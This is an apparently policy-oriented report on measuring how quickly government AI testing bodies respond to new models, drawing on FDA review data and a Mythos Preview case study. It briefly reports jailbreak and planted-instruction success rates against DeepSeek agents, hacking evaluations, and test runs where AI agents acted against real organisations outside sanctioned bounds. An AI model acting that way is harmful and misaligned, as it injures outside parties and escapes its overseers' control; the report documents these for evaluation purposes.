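The DeepSeek report was the slowest and among the broadest. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, what they cost to run, and how many people downloaded them.

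Even excellent staff can't speed up some measurements. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI compared downloads a month after release with those of earlier models at the same age. It could not have finished that comparison before 6 December, and it published the report on 12 December. Leaving out the download figures might have let CAISI publish a few weeks earlier without testing any faster.

### Recording errors and their direction

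Counting one report as several cases distorts an average. CAISI made one decision to publish its DeepSeek findings, but the table has three rows for it. Counting all eight published rows gives an average of about 67 days. Counting the DeepSeek report once, dated from its newest model, gives six cases and an average of about 26 days. Here the error makes CAISI look slower, but it would make CAISI look faster if a quick report had covered three new models at once.

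The median is much steadier than the average, at 35 days with eight rows and 32.5 with six. Dating the DeepSeek report from R1 instead of V3.1 raises the six-row average to 61 days but leaves the median at 32.5.

Leaving out models that the government never tested makes the government look faster than it is. A list built from test reports will always leave these models out, so the evaluator should list the models first, using a rule fixed in advance. For its July post, UK AISI chose open-weight models that were candidates to lead in hacking ability when they came out, and the evaluator could use a similar rule.

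The evaluator should keep a model with no report in the record as a censored observation, meaning that the duration is known only to exceed some number of days. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been out for 43 days without a report by 5 December, already longer than any of CAISI's five most recent reports took. Its entry should be "more than 43". Adding it to the six cases gives a median of 34 days, which will not change however late the report is. The average cannot be calculated unless the report arrives.

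A missing notice is weak evidence that no test took place. CAISI may have tested Kimi K3.1 Pro privately, or published a report somewhere other than its list of notices. For example, no summary in that list names Kimi K2 Thinking, although the report on that model is on NIST's website, so it also helps to search for each model by name.

The biggest gap in the record is unpublished findings. CAISI said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some were of models that "remain unreleased", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then CAISI had published reports on five models, and two joint reports with Britain in late 2024 had covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. If each evaluation tested one model, the public has seen reports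 on these seven, or about one in six.

Other documents also contain traces of this unpublished testing. The V4 Pro report includes a chart based on tests of 35 models, most of which have no report of their own. CAISI also scored Kimi K2.5, as Digital Today noted, but the model does not appear in CAISI's list. UK AISI's July post mentions internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It doesn't name the models, so an evaluator can't give each one a row in the record, but the public waited at least nine months after their release for any result.

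Some tests might never become public if nothing went wrong. UK AISI disclosed that on 28 July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The disclosure gives an exact date for the test.

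Unpublished findings skew the public record in an unknown direction. If testing bodies tend to publish their quick work and shelve the rest, the record makes them look faster than they are. If they privately brief officials within days, it makes government look slower than it is, as it does with R1. There can be good reasons to keep findings secret. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI models with limited or no guardrails. The results of testing those models could help attackers. But a testing body could publish the dates of its tests without the findings, and a record of response times needs only the dates.

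Early access makes testers look faster because they start work before the model is public. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the American agreements allow tests before release. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. It published its Mythos Preview post within a week of the announcement, but an outsider can't tell from that whether the testers had the model for three days or two months.

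This problem hardly arises for Chinese open-weight models, because CAISI can download them when everyone else does. An evaluator should therefore keep them separate from American models that the testers may have seen before release.

A delayed release of the weights creates the opposite error. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners in the meantime. CAISI's report came out 34 days after the announcement and about 20 days after the release of the weights. If CAISI could not test the model in those two weeks, it is unfair to include them in its response time. The Japanese report came out 77 days after the announcement and about 63 days after the release of the weights.

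Model names can also mislead, because different versions can share one. On 13 May 2026 UK AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An evaluator who matched these results to the original announcement would record a response time of 36 days, although the institute responded to the first version within a week. The newer version needs its own start date.

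Agencies also edit their pages after publishing them. NIST updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August, and using that date would give a response time of 27 days instead of 7. The cover of the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, but the report includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI was still editing it on 17 July, the day it came out. Using the cover date would give 22 days instead of 31. Saving a copy of each page when it first appears prevents both mistakes.

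Finally, a testing body can publish a preliminary report sooner than a full one. An early partial answer can be more useful than a complete one a month later. But the 7 days for Kimi K3, whose report was fairly labelled "preliminary", and the 31 for GLM-5.2 measure different products, and a testing body could improve its average by publishing less each time. Kimi K3 therefore needs two entries. The first is 7 days, for the preliminary report. The second is "more than 132 days", for the fuller tests. In July, UK AISI said that it intended to put the model through the same tests as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out, but its list of posts showed no such report by 25 November.

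## Estimating how long the response would have taken without the institution

CAISI's seven-day report on Kimi K3 saved time only if the same finding would have come later without CAISI. An evaluator can't observe how much later, so they have to estimate it from other cases, such as the same government in an earlier year or another government with no testing body. Each comparison assumes something about what would have happened anyway, and changing that assumption can greatly change the estimate.

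### Four comparisons and what they assume

In an invented example, Government A opens a testing body in January 2026 and Government B never opens one. The table shows the median number of days from a model's release to a published government finding.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Government B | 50 | 35 | −15 |

The weakest design is a before-and-after comparison, which attributes all of Government A's 40-day improvement to its testing body. This assumes nothing else changed between the two years. Government B also became 15 days faster without a testing body, perhaps because both governments began using the same free software, so 40 days is probably too high an estimate.

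Comparing periods with more staff and fewer staff is usually better. Suppose Government A took 25 days to respond in early 2026, when it had 20 testers, and 15 days later on, when it had 40. The 20 extra testers coincided with a response 10 days faster, in the same organisation and under the same laws. If response times repeatedly shorten when staff numbers rise and lengthen when they fall, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. This comparison assumes that whatever led the government to hire testers did not also speed up its response in other ways. It is also a poor guide to how long a response would take with no testers. Extending the same straight line to zero testers gives 35 days, but Government A took 60 before its testing body existed.

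Comparing a government that has a testing body with one that doesn't gives an estimated saving of 15 days in 2026 (20 days versus 35). Anything that sped up both governments equally does not affect the estimate. But the estimate is only right if the two would otherwise have been equally fast, and in 2025 Government A was 10 days slower.

Difference-in-differences compares changes in response times instead of the times themselves. Government A's time fell by 40 days, from 60 to 20, and Government B's fell by 15, so the testing body saved an estimated 25 days. This method works even if Government A has always been slower or new software helped both governments. It assumes that, without the testing body, both governments' times would have fallen by the same amount. The estimate can change if "the same amount" means the same percentage instead of the same number of days. Government B's time fell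 by 30%, and if Government A's would also have fallen by 30%, to 42 days, the testing body saved 22 days. Several years of earlier data help an evaluator check whether the two governments' times used to change by similar amounts.

This order of strength is only a rule of thumb, because a difference-in-differences estimate based on one very different country can be worse than a careful comparison of staffing levels.

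### Drug review after 1992

Drug regulation is the best-documented case of a government expanding an agency's capacity to get faster decisions. Companies can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992, after years of complaints about delays, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications and use the money to hire more staff. In return, the FDA agreed to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve, a deadline later cut to ten months.

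The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 act to 9.9 months after another law passed in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1,355 products approved between 1980 and 2022. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop of almost 17 months to the fees, even though Congress also created new expedited routes over those decades. More than half of the approvals benefited from routes or designations that did not require a drug to be better than existing treatments.

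Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, tried to separate the effect of the fees from the existing trend in approval times. They modelled the logarithm of approval time for 662 approved drugs, with a trend for the whole period, extra trends for the years after the fees began, and controls for the type of disease, priority status and the applicant's nationality. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year. They fell by a further 7.6% a year from 1992 to 1997, and by a further 3.6% a year from 1997 to 2002.

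Setting the extra trends to zero in the model gives the counterfactual. Between 1991 and 2002 the average approval time fell from 24.2 months to 14.2. The model predicts that without the fees it would have fallen only to 20.4. The user-fee acts therefore account for 6.2 of the 10 months, or 62%. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 10 months to the acts, overstating their effect by more than half.

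Even this estimate is uncertain, because the 1.7% trend has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A true trend anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.3% a year would fit the data reasonably well. Repeating the calculation with those two values, while keeping the final 14.2 months fixed, gives the acts' share of the improvement as anywhere from about a third to nearly all. This range is rough, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on a trend that nobody could observe after 1992.

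Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) compared staffing levels more directly. Among 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of funding for staff mattered much more than whether companies or taxpayers provided it. This is the closest any field has come to measuring the relationship between government capacity and speed. Because the data start 15 years before the fees, the result does not rest only on one change in the law.

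But capacity depends on more than the number of staff. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, cites work by Mary Olson in which a heavier workload was associated with longer reviews even after the fees had brought in more resources. Extra reviewers will not shorten the queue if the workload grows in proportion. A study from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated that the FDA's cancer and antiviral divisions approved drugs about twice as fast as the average division, without more resources or simpler work. If so, management and working habits can matter as much as hiring.

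The FDA received the fees and the deadlines together, which makes it harder to tell how much each one sped up reviews. The agency might have missed the deadlines without the fees, or spent the fees on more thorough reviews if it had no deadlines. An evaluator would face the same problem if a government opened an AI testing body and ordered it to publish within 30 days.

Reviewers also control only part of the wait for approval, which is the wait patients care about. The FDA can meet its deadline by sending a company a letter that lists the problems with its application, and the company must then fix them before the drug can be approved. Berndt and colleagues found that the FDA generally met its targets for acting on applications during the first five years of the fees, yet only 14% of the standard drugs it eventually approved were approved within 12 months.

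### Whether faster reviews were less safe

A faster response that is wrong may be worse than a slow one, and researchers disagree about whether this happened with drugs. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) found that among drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, those reviewed faster had a higher number of serious adverse reactions, after adjusting for how widely patients used each drug, how novel it was and other differences. The fees companies paid had little effect once she accounted for review speed, so any harm seems to have come from the faster reviews rather than the fees themselves.

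*Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no association between review time and adverse events after controlling for other factors. Grabowski and Wang argued that many serious reactions are too rare to appear in trials before approval, however long the FDA reviews the results. They recommended spending more on monitoring drugs after approval.

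The evidence on last-minute rushing is more consistent. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA decisions piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals and serious safety warnings. They suspect that the rush harms the final stage of review, when officials settle the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks. The FDA objected to an earlier version of the finding, and Daniel Carpenter corrected some errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline had severe safety problems (about 13 drugs), compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11).

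Regulators may rush decisions even without official deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before big national holidays. Drugs approved in those surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths.

Another possible explanation for the deadline results is that reviewers settle easy cases early and leave the doubtful drugs for the last week. Those drugs would have caused more trouble anyway. Carpenter and his co-authors tried to deal with this by matching similar drugs, but matching works only on differences that researchers can record.

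### The FDA's staff cuts of 2025

If adding staff made reviews faster, losing staff should make them slower. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA's drug centre lost 1,093 of its roughly 6,000 employees (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). If the effect of 3.3 months per 100 staff were linear, that loss would lengthen reviews by about 36 months.

Nothing like that happened in 2025. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, a consultancy's summary of an Endpoints News analysis, says that only two of the 53 drugs newly approved that year took more than 12 months to review. The FDA had extended both reviews to look at new data. There were smaller signs of strain. RBC Capital Markets analysts calculated that 78% of approvals in the second half of the year were on time, compared with a usual 85–90%. Becker's *FDA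 drug delays rise in Q3* describes another RBC analysis, which found that missed deadlines rose from an average of 4% to 11% in the third quarter.

The straight-line prediction was never realistic, since an estimate from an agency adding staff before 2000 need not apply to a larger agency losing staff. The cuts are also a weak test. According to Citeline's *US Likely To Lose Its First Approver Advantage After FDA Layoffs*, officials designed the mass layoffs of April 2025 to spare product reviewers, although the cuts hit support and policy staff whom the reviewers depend on. Much of the work on drugs approved in 2025 also came before the departures, most of which fell in the last quarter of the fiscal year. The effects may take longer to appear. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026.

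The 53-drug count also has a statistical flaw. It includes only drugs the FDA approved, so it would omit an application stuck in the queue because of the cuts.

### Counting the cases that are still waiting

The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 shows how large the waiting group can be. By 30 September 2025 the FDA had acted on 2,283 submissions from that year, and another 1,672, or 42% of the total, were still under review and within their deadlines. The FDA sensibly gives both its current score and the best score it could still reach.

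Time-to-event analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival, handles such cases properly. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the chance of a response today, given that there has been none so far. If 20 models are still waiting for a government report on the morning of day 30 and one gets its report that day, the hazard for day 30 is 1 in 20, or 5%. The usual model is

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(bC)

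Here h(t) is the hazard on day t, C is the institution's capacity and h₀(t) is the hazard when C is zero. C could be 1 for a government with a testing body and 0 for one without, or it could be the number of testers divided by ten. Each extra unit of C multiplies the hazard by exp(b), so the hazard doubles if b is 0.69. The median wait is about 35 days at a steady hazard of 2% a day and about 17 days at 4%.

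To estimate b, the method takes each day on which a response came and calculates the chance that, of all the models still waiting, the one that got the response would be the one to get it. Suppose five models are waiting, two under a government with a testing body and three under governments without one, and one of the first two gets a report. If capacity makes no difference, the chance that it would be this model is 1 in 5. If capacity doubles the hazard, each of the first two models counts double, so the chance is 2 in 7, or 29%. The observed report is therefore more likely if capacity doubles the hazard. The estimate is the value of b that gives the largest product when these chances are multiplied across all the response days. The unknown h₀(t) cancels out, so the method doesn't require a guess at its value.

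Censored cases affect the result because they count among the models still waiting for a report. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, counts as waiting on days 7, 31, 34, 36 and 40, when other reports came out, and leaves the calculation after day 43, when the record closed.

The approach also avoids a bias that affected part of the drug research. Berndt and colleagues tested whether approvals were slower when the FDA had no confirmed commissioner. In one version of the analysis, any vacancy during a review was associated with a 48% longer approval time, which they thought implausible. A long review has more time to overlap with a vacancy, so slow reviews and vacancies would be correlated even if vacancies caused no delay. A hazard model can let C change from day to day and compare days with a commissioner to days without one. An evaluator should do the same to test whether a change of minister delays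 AI reports.

The method assumes that capacity multiplies the hazard by the same factor on every day, which may be false. For example, a prepared testing body might be far more likely than an unprepared government to publish in the first two weeks but no more likely after that. Fitting separate models to testing and to publication would help. The method also assumes that cases leave the record for reasons unrelated to how long their responses would have taken. Closing the record on a fixed date is consistent with this assumption, but removing a model when its successor comes out violates it if testers tend to skip models that they expect to be replaced soon.

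### How little a handful of cases can prove

A hazard model still needs enough completed responses to work with. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and a 5% threshold, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If half the cases have high capacity and half low, the approximate number of completed responses needed to detect a rate ratio r is

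D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln r)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% power. CAISI published six reports in the year to September 2026, so the last column shows how long a record of six a year would take to reach each number.

| Capacity multiplies the response rate by | Completed responses needed | Years at six a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 191 | 32 |
| 2 | 66 | 11 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.5 |
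| 5 | 13 | About 2 |

Doubling the response rate would be a big success for any government programme, but demonstrating it from CAISI's reports alone would take until the late 2030s. The formula is rough for small numbers, so the 13 is optimistic. Censored cases don't count towards these totals, although they improve the estimate. Adding other countries' reports would help, but less than adding the same number of independent reports, because two governments testing the same model are partly reacting to the same event.

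With very few cases, it is simpler to count the possible orderings. If we count the DeepSeek report once and date it from DeepSeek V3.1, CAISI's two reports from 2025 took about 40 and 36 days, and its four from 2026 took 7, 7, 31 and 34. Every report from 2026 was faster than both reports from 2025. There are 15 ways to choose which two of six reports are the slowest, so this split would occur by luck 1 time in 15. That gives a one-sided p-value of 6.7%, which misses the usual 5% threshold even though no other ordering of these reports could give a lower one. If we also count the opposite split as equally surprising, the p-value doubles to 13%.

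Adding Kimi K3.1 Pro weakens the result. It has already waited longer than 40 days, so it ranks slowest of the seven, and the two cases from 2025 rank fifth and sixth. Of the 21 possible pairs, four have a rank sum at least as high as that of the 2025 pair, which gives a p-value of 19%. The calendar year is also a poor substitute for capacity, unless staffing records show that CAISI had more capacity in 2026.

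An evaluator can sometimes learn more from a single case than from a weak average, because one case may show the most time an institution could have saved, as the DeepSeek R1 case did for extra testers. With Kimi K3, preparation saved roughly the time a government starting from nothing would have needed to build the simulated company network. UK AISI's internal records should show how long its staff spent building it.

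### Rival explanations

Even if the record eventually showed that responses became reliably faster after a government built up its testing body, there would still be several explanations that have little to do with it.

Responses may have become faster because automated tests improved. If a university publishes a test that runs by itself overnight, every government can respond faster, including those with no specialists. But software that UK AISI wrote is part of the institute's contribution, so an evaluator would need a dated list of the tests in each report and who made them. The testing body could also time its staff as they re-evaluate a 2025 model with 2026 software. If the same team needs two days instead of ten, the software explains most of the gain.

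Newer models may also be easier to run. A tester can start sooner when the weights are available on the first day, when common software already supports the model, or when last month's version worked in much the same way. Drug applications also differ in how long they take to review. Berndt and colleagues found that priority drugs took 61% as long as standard ones. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed 637 applications and found that features affecting the FDA's time targets were more common in some divisions than in others. For example, a drug with a new active ingredient gets two more months, and a major late addition to the application can extend the deadline by three. The equivalent record for AI would include each model's size, how the testers got access, whether they had tested an earlier version, and how many hours they spent setting it up.

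Political attention can speed up a response even when capacity stays the same. The instruction in the AI Action Plan may have sped up CAISI's DeepSeek report. In drug regulation, patient groups pressed for faster approval of AIDS treatments, and the FDA gave those applications priority. The dates of ministerial instructions and major news stories would help separate the effect of attention from that of capacity. If the testing body also quickly handles models that nobody in politics noticed, attention is a less convincing explanation.

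The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that governments build testing capacity when they already intend to act fast. A government worried about AI hires testers, but it also answers emails sooner, clears reports faster and lets officials publish. Its worry then causes both the testing body and the faster response. Something similar may be true of the FDA, because the Congress that paid for more reviewers in 1992 also wanted quicker approvals and set deadlines for them.

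To test this explanation, an evaluator would first look at the years before the testing body opened. If responses were already speeding up, the government's intentions probably explain part of the later gain. It also helps to find staffing changes made for reasons unrelated to speed, such as a hiring freeze across the whole civil service. The FDA cuts of 2025 are more useful than most staffing changes because they came from a drive to shrink the federal government, but the decision to spare reviewers weakened them as a test.

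To separate these explanations, an evaluator needs monthly staff numbers by role, start and end dates for every interval in the response, and a record of what the testers were waiting for at each stage. Most of this already exists in payroll systems and email.

A testing body could also deliberately create a fair comparison. When two models come out in the same week and there are not enough specialists for both, its managers could toss a coin to decide which model gets the larger team. Over many such pairs, differences in software, models and politics would tend to balance out between the larger and smaller teams. This would measure the effect of extra testers inside an existing institution, but it can't show what a government with no testing body would have done.

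## Comparing governments that faced the same model

Comparing two governments is fairest when both face the same model, because the model's abilities, timing and press coverage are then the same for both. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best case so far, because it alarmed British, American and European authorities within weeks.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

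### What the British testers found

UK AISI published its evaluation on 13 April, six days after the announcement. It used capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also tested models on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control systems, but Shah reported that a newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts a month later.

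The simulated networks had no defenders, no monitoring software and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Five months of responses

The days in this table run from Anthropic's announcement.

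| Date in 2026 | Day | Government | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, within days | Not exact | US | Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair brief bank executives |
| 13 Apr | 6 | UK | UK AISI publishes its test |
| 15 Apr | 8 | UK | Ministers write to business leaders |
| By 21 Apr | 14 at most | US | CAISI reportedly testing the model |
| 20–24 Apr | 13 to 17 | UK | Ofcom writes to operators of essential services |
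| 15 May | 38 | UK | Financial authorities issue a joint statement to firms |
| 30–31 May | 53 or 54 | EU | Anthropic offers access to the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Early June | About 62 | US | The national cyberdefence agency gets full access |
| 1 Jul | 85 | EU | Commission confirms that access has not yet happened |
| 10 Sep | 156 | EU | Commission confirms that its agency is testing Mythos 5, a successor |

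None of these acts is a binding order against Mythos Preview.

In Britain, UK AISI was among the select users Anthropic allowed to test the model, according to *Cyber Security*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin. Two days after the institute published, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Ofcom, the communications regulator, followed a week later. On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a statement to financial firms. It added no new requirements but signalled how the regulator expects firms to apply the existing ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

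American officials also reacted within days. Esrot, citing a Bloomberg story, reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, briefed Wall Street executives in April. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls the meeting "impromptu" and says the White House hastily set up a task force.

By 21 April CAISI was testing the model and the National Security Agency was using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, did not have it. CISA got full access about nine weeks after the announcement, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

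The EU waited longest. In May a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had been trying for weeks to get the model without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission it would give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

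In September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He named ENISA, not the EU AI Office, as the recipient, and as far as the public record shows, the AI Office never got Mythos Preview. ENISA waited at most 93 days for Mythos 5, counted from the model's release on 9 June.

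### Budgets and legal powers

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer adds about $5 million a year from a temporary government loan to CAISI's total. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

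The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its job and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. UK AISI already has about as much money as the think tank wants for CAISI.

UK AISI has the larger budget, but it was not faster than CAISI on the open-weight models that both bodies reported on separately. CAISI was about 11 weeks faster with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the two took about equally long over GLM-5.2. The Mythos Preview result does seem to fit the difference in budgets, since UK AISI published in six days and CAISI published no report on the model.

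Government priorities probably explain these differences better than money does. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish on Chinese models, but that instruction did not apply to an unreleased American model like Mythos Preview. UK AISI covered V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in a single post.

It may also need permission. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Any ban was incomplete, because NIST published CAISI reports on three Chinese models between July and September. A ban in June also can't explain why CAISI said nothing publicly about Mythos Preview in April and May. But as with DeepSeek-R1, officials above the testers can affect when a report is published.

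The most important part of the EU's governance capacity was a law whose enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, 117 days after Anthropic's announcement. Regnier had said beforehand that the Commission would then "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

ENISA had access within 39 days of that date, as one would expect if the new powers had put pressure on Anthropic. But there are other explanations. Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began, and the US government had lifted restrictions on the model on 30 June. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company.

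The AI Office has since used its powers in a different case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that by mid-October the office had sent both companies requests for information about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act applies to such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

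### Why some governments got the model first

UK AISI had published its test by day 6, while the EU's ENISA was still testing on day 156, at least 150 days later. ENISA could not have published by day 6 however many testers it had, because it did not have the model. Access to the model is therefore a confounder in this comparison, meaning it affects speed and may differ between governments for reasons unrelated to capacity.

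The EU's experience with OpenAI suggests that Anthropic's choice mattered. In May, OpenAI was sharing its GPT-5.5-Cyber model with the AI Office while Anthropic had still not given the Commission access. ENISA also got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it got Mythos 5. The EU had the same staff, budget and laws for both companies in May, so those can't explain the different outcomes.

But Anthropic's initial reluctance accounts for only about a third of ENISA's wait. Anthropic made its offer after 53 or 54 days, and another 102 or 103 passed before the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access. In early June, Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source close to the talks as saying that the EU still had to set up a framework for secure access. The EU could have prepared for that earlier.

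On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. By 1 July the offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", the Commission said in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Anthropic was still talking to the US government about access for international partners after the ban ended. The last 102 days or so therefore include both delays the EU could have avoided and delays only the US government could have shortened, and no public source separates them.

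UK AISI's early access may have been a result of its capacity. The institute has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 the previous autumn. A company that wants a credible outside check has good reason to choose testers who can finish within days and keep the model secure. If Anthropic chose UK AISI for that reason, subtracting the effect of access would remove part of what the institute achieved. If Anthropic chose it because of personal contacts or good relations between the two governments, counting that effect would give the institute too much credit. Only Anthropic knows which reasons mattered.

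Measuring from the date UK AISI got access to the model would show how fast its testers worked, but neither UK AISI nor Anthropic has published that date. Many of Anthropic's partners had used the model for several weeks by 7 April. If UK AISI had it for as long, its work took several weeks instead of six days.

Access to the model also varied among US agencies, although they were all part of the same national government and dealing with the same developer. CISA's staff had shrunk by more than a third, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had delayed its access. An April email from the White House budget office, quoted in the Miami Herald, suggests another cause that did not depend on CISA's staffing. Officials wanted safeguards in place before possibly releasing a modified version of the model to government departments.

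### From a published test to protection

Publishing a test helps only if somebody acts on it, and documents show that British officials did. Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* reports that the ministers' letter of 15 April cited UK AISI's testing, and Ofcom cited it the following week. This is better evidence that the testing contributed than the dates alone, because the officials who wrote the warnings named it as a reason for them.

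The ministers might have written anyway, since Anthropic had already publicly described what its model could do. UK AISI's report gave them an independent finding to cite instead of a company's description of its own product, which probably made the letter easier to write and more convincing. It may also have brought the letter forward, perhaps by days, but the record doesn't show by how much. The message changed as officials repeated it. Ofcom told operators that the model was "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones, while Digital Watch's summary of the ministers' letter uses the word "substantially".

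If the end event is a warning to banks, the order of the governments may reverse. Bessent and Powell told American bank executives about Mythos Preview within days, although CAISI had published nothing. British financial authorities issued their joint statement on day 38. By this measure the United States looks faster, despite its smaller testing budget.

That comparison is not quite fair, because the American warning was a private meeting with a few executives, while the British one was a public document for every regulated firm. British regulators may also have spoken to the big banks earlier. To add the EU to the comparison, an evaluator would have to include warnings from the financial regulators and cybersecurity agencies of 27 member states as well as from the European bodies.

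Software developers provided the earliest protection on record, before any of the public government responses. By the day of the announcement, they had fixed two flaws that Anthropic had reported: a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. They had also fixed several flaws in Linux that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

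But a fix protects only the people who install it, and governments can help get fixes installed. An evaluator could count the days until most hospitals and banks in each country had installed the updates, and check whether the warnings shortened that time. This would come much closer to measuring protection than the date of a report. Access to the model is a poor measure too, as CISA's case shows. When the agency finally got Mythos Preview, the White House had still not set clear rules for using it, according to Defense One.

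### The order of 12 June

The US government took binding action three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The release came on 9 June, two months after the Mythos Preview announcement. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the last controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

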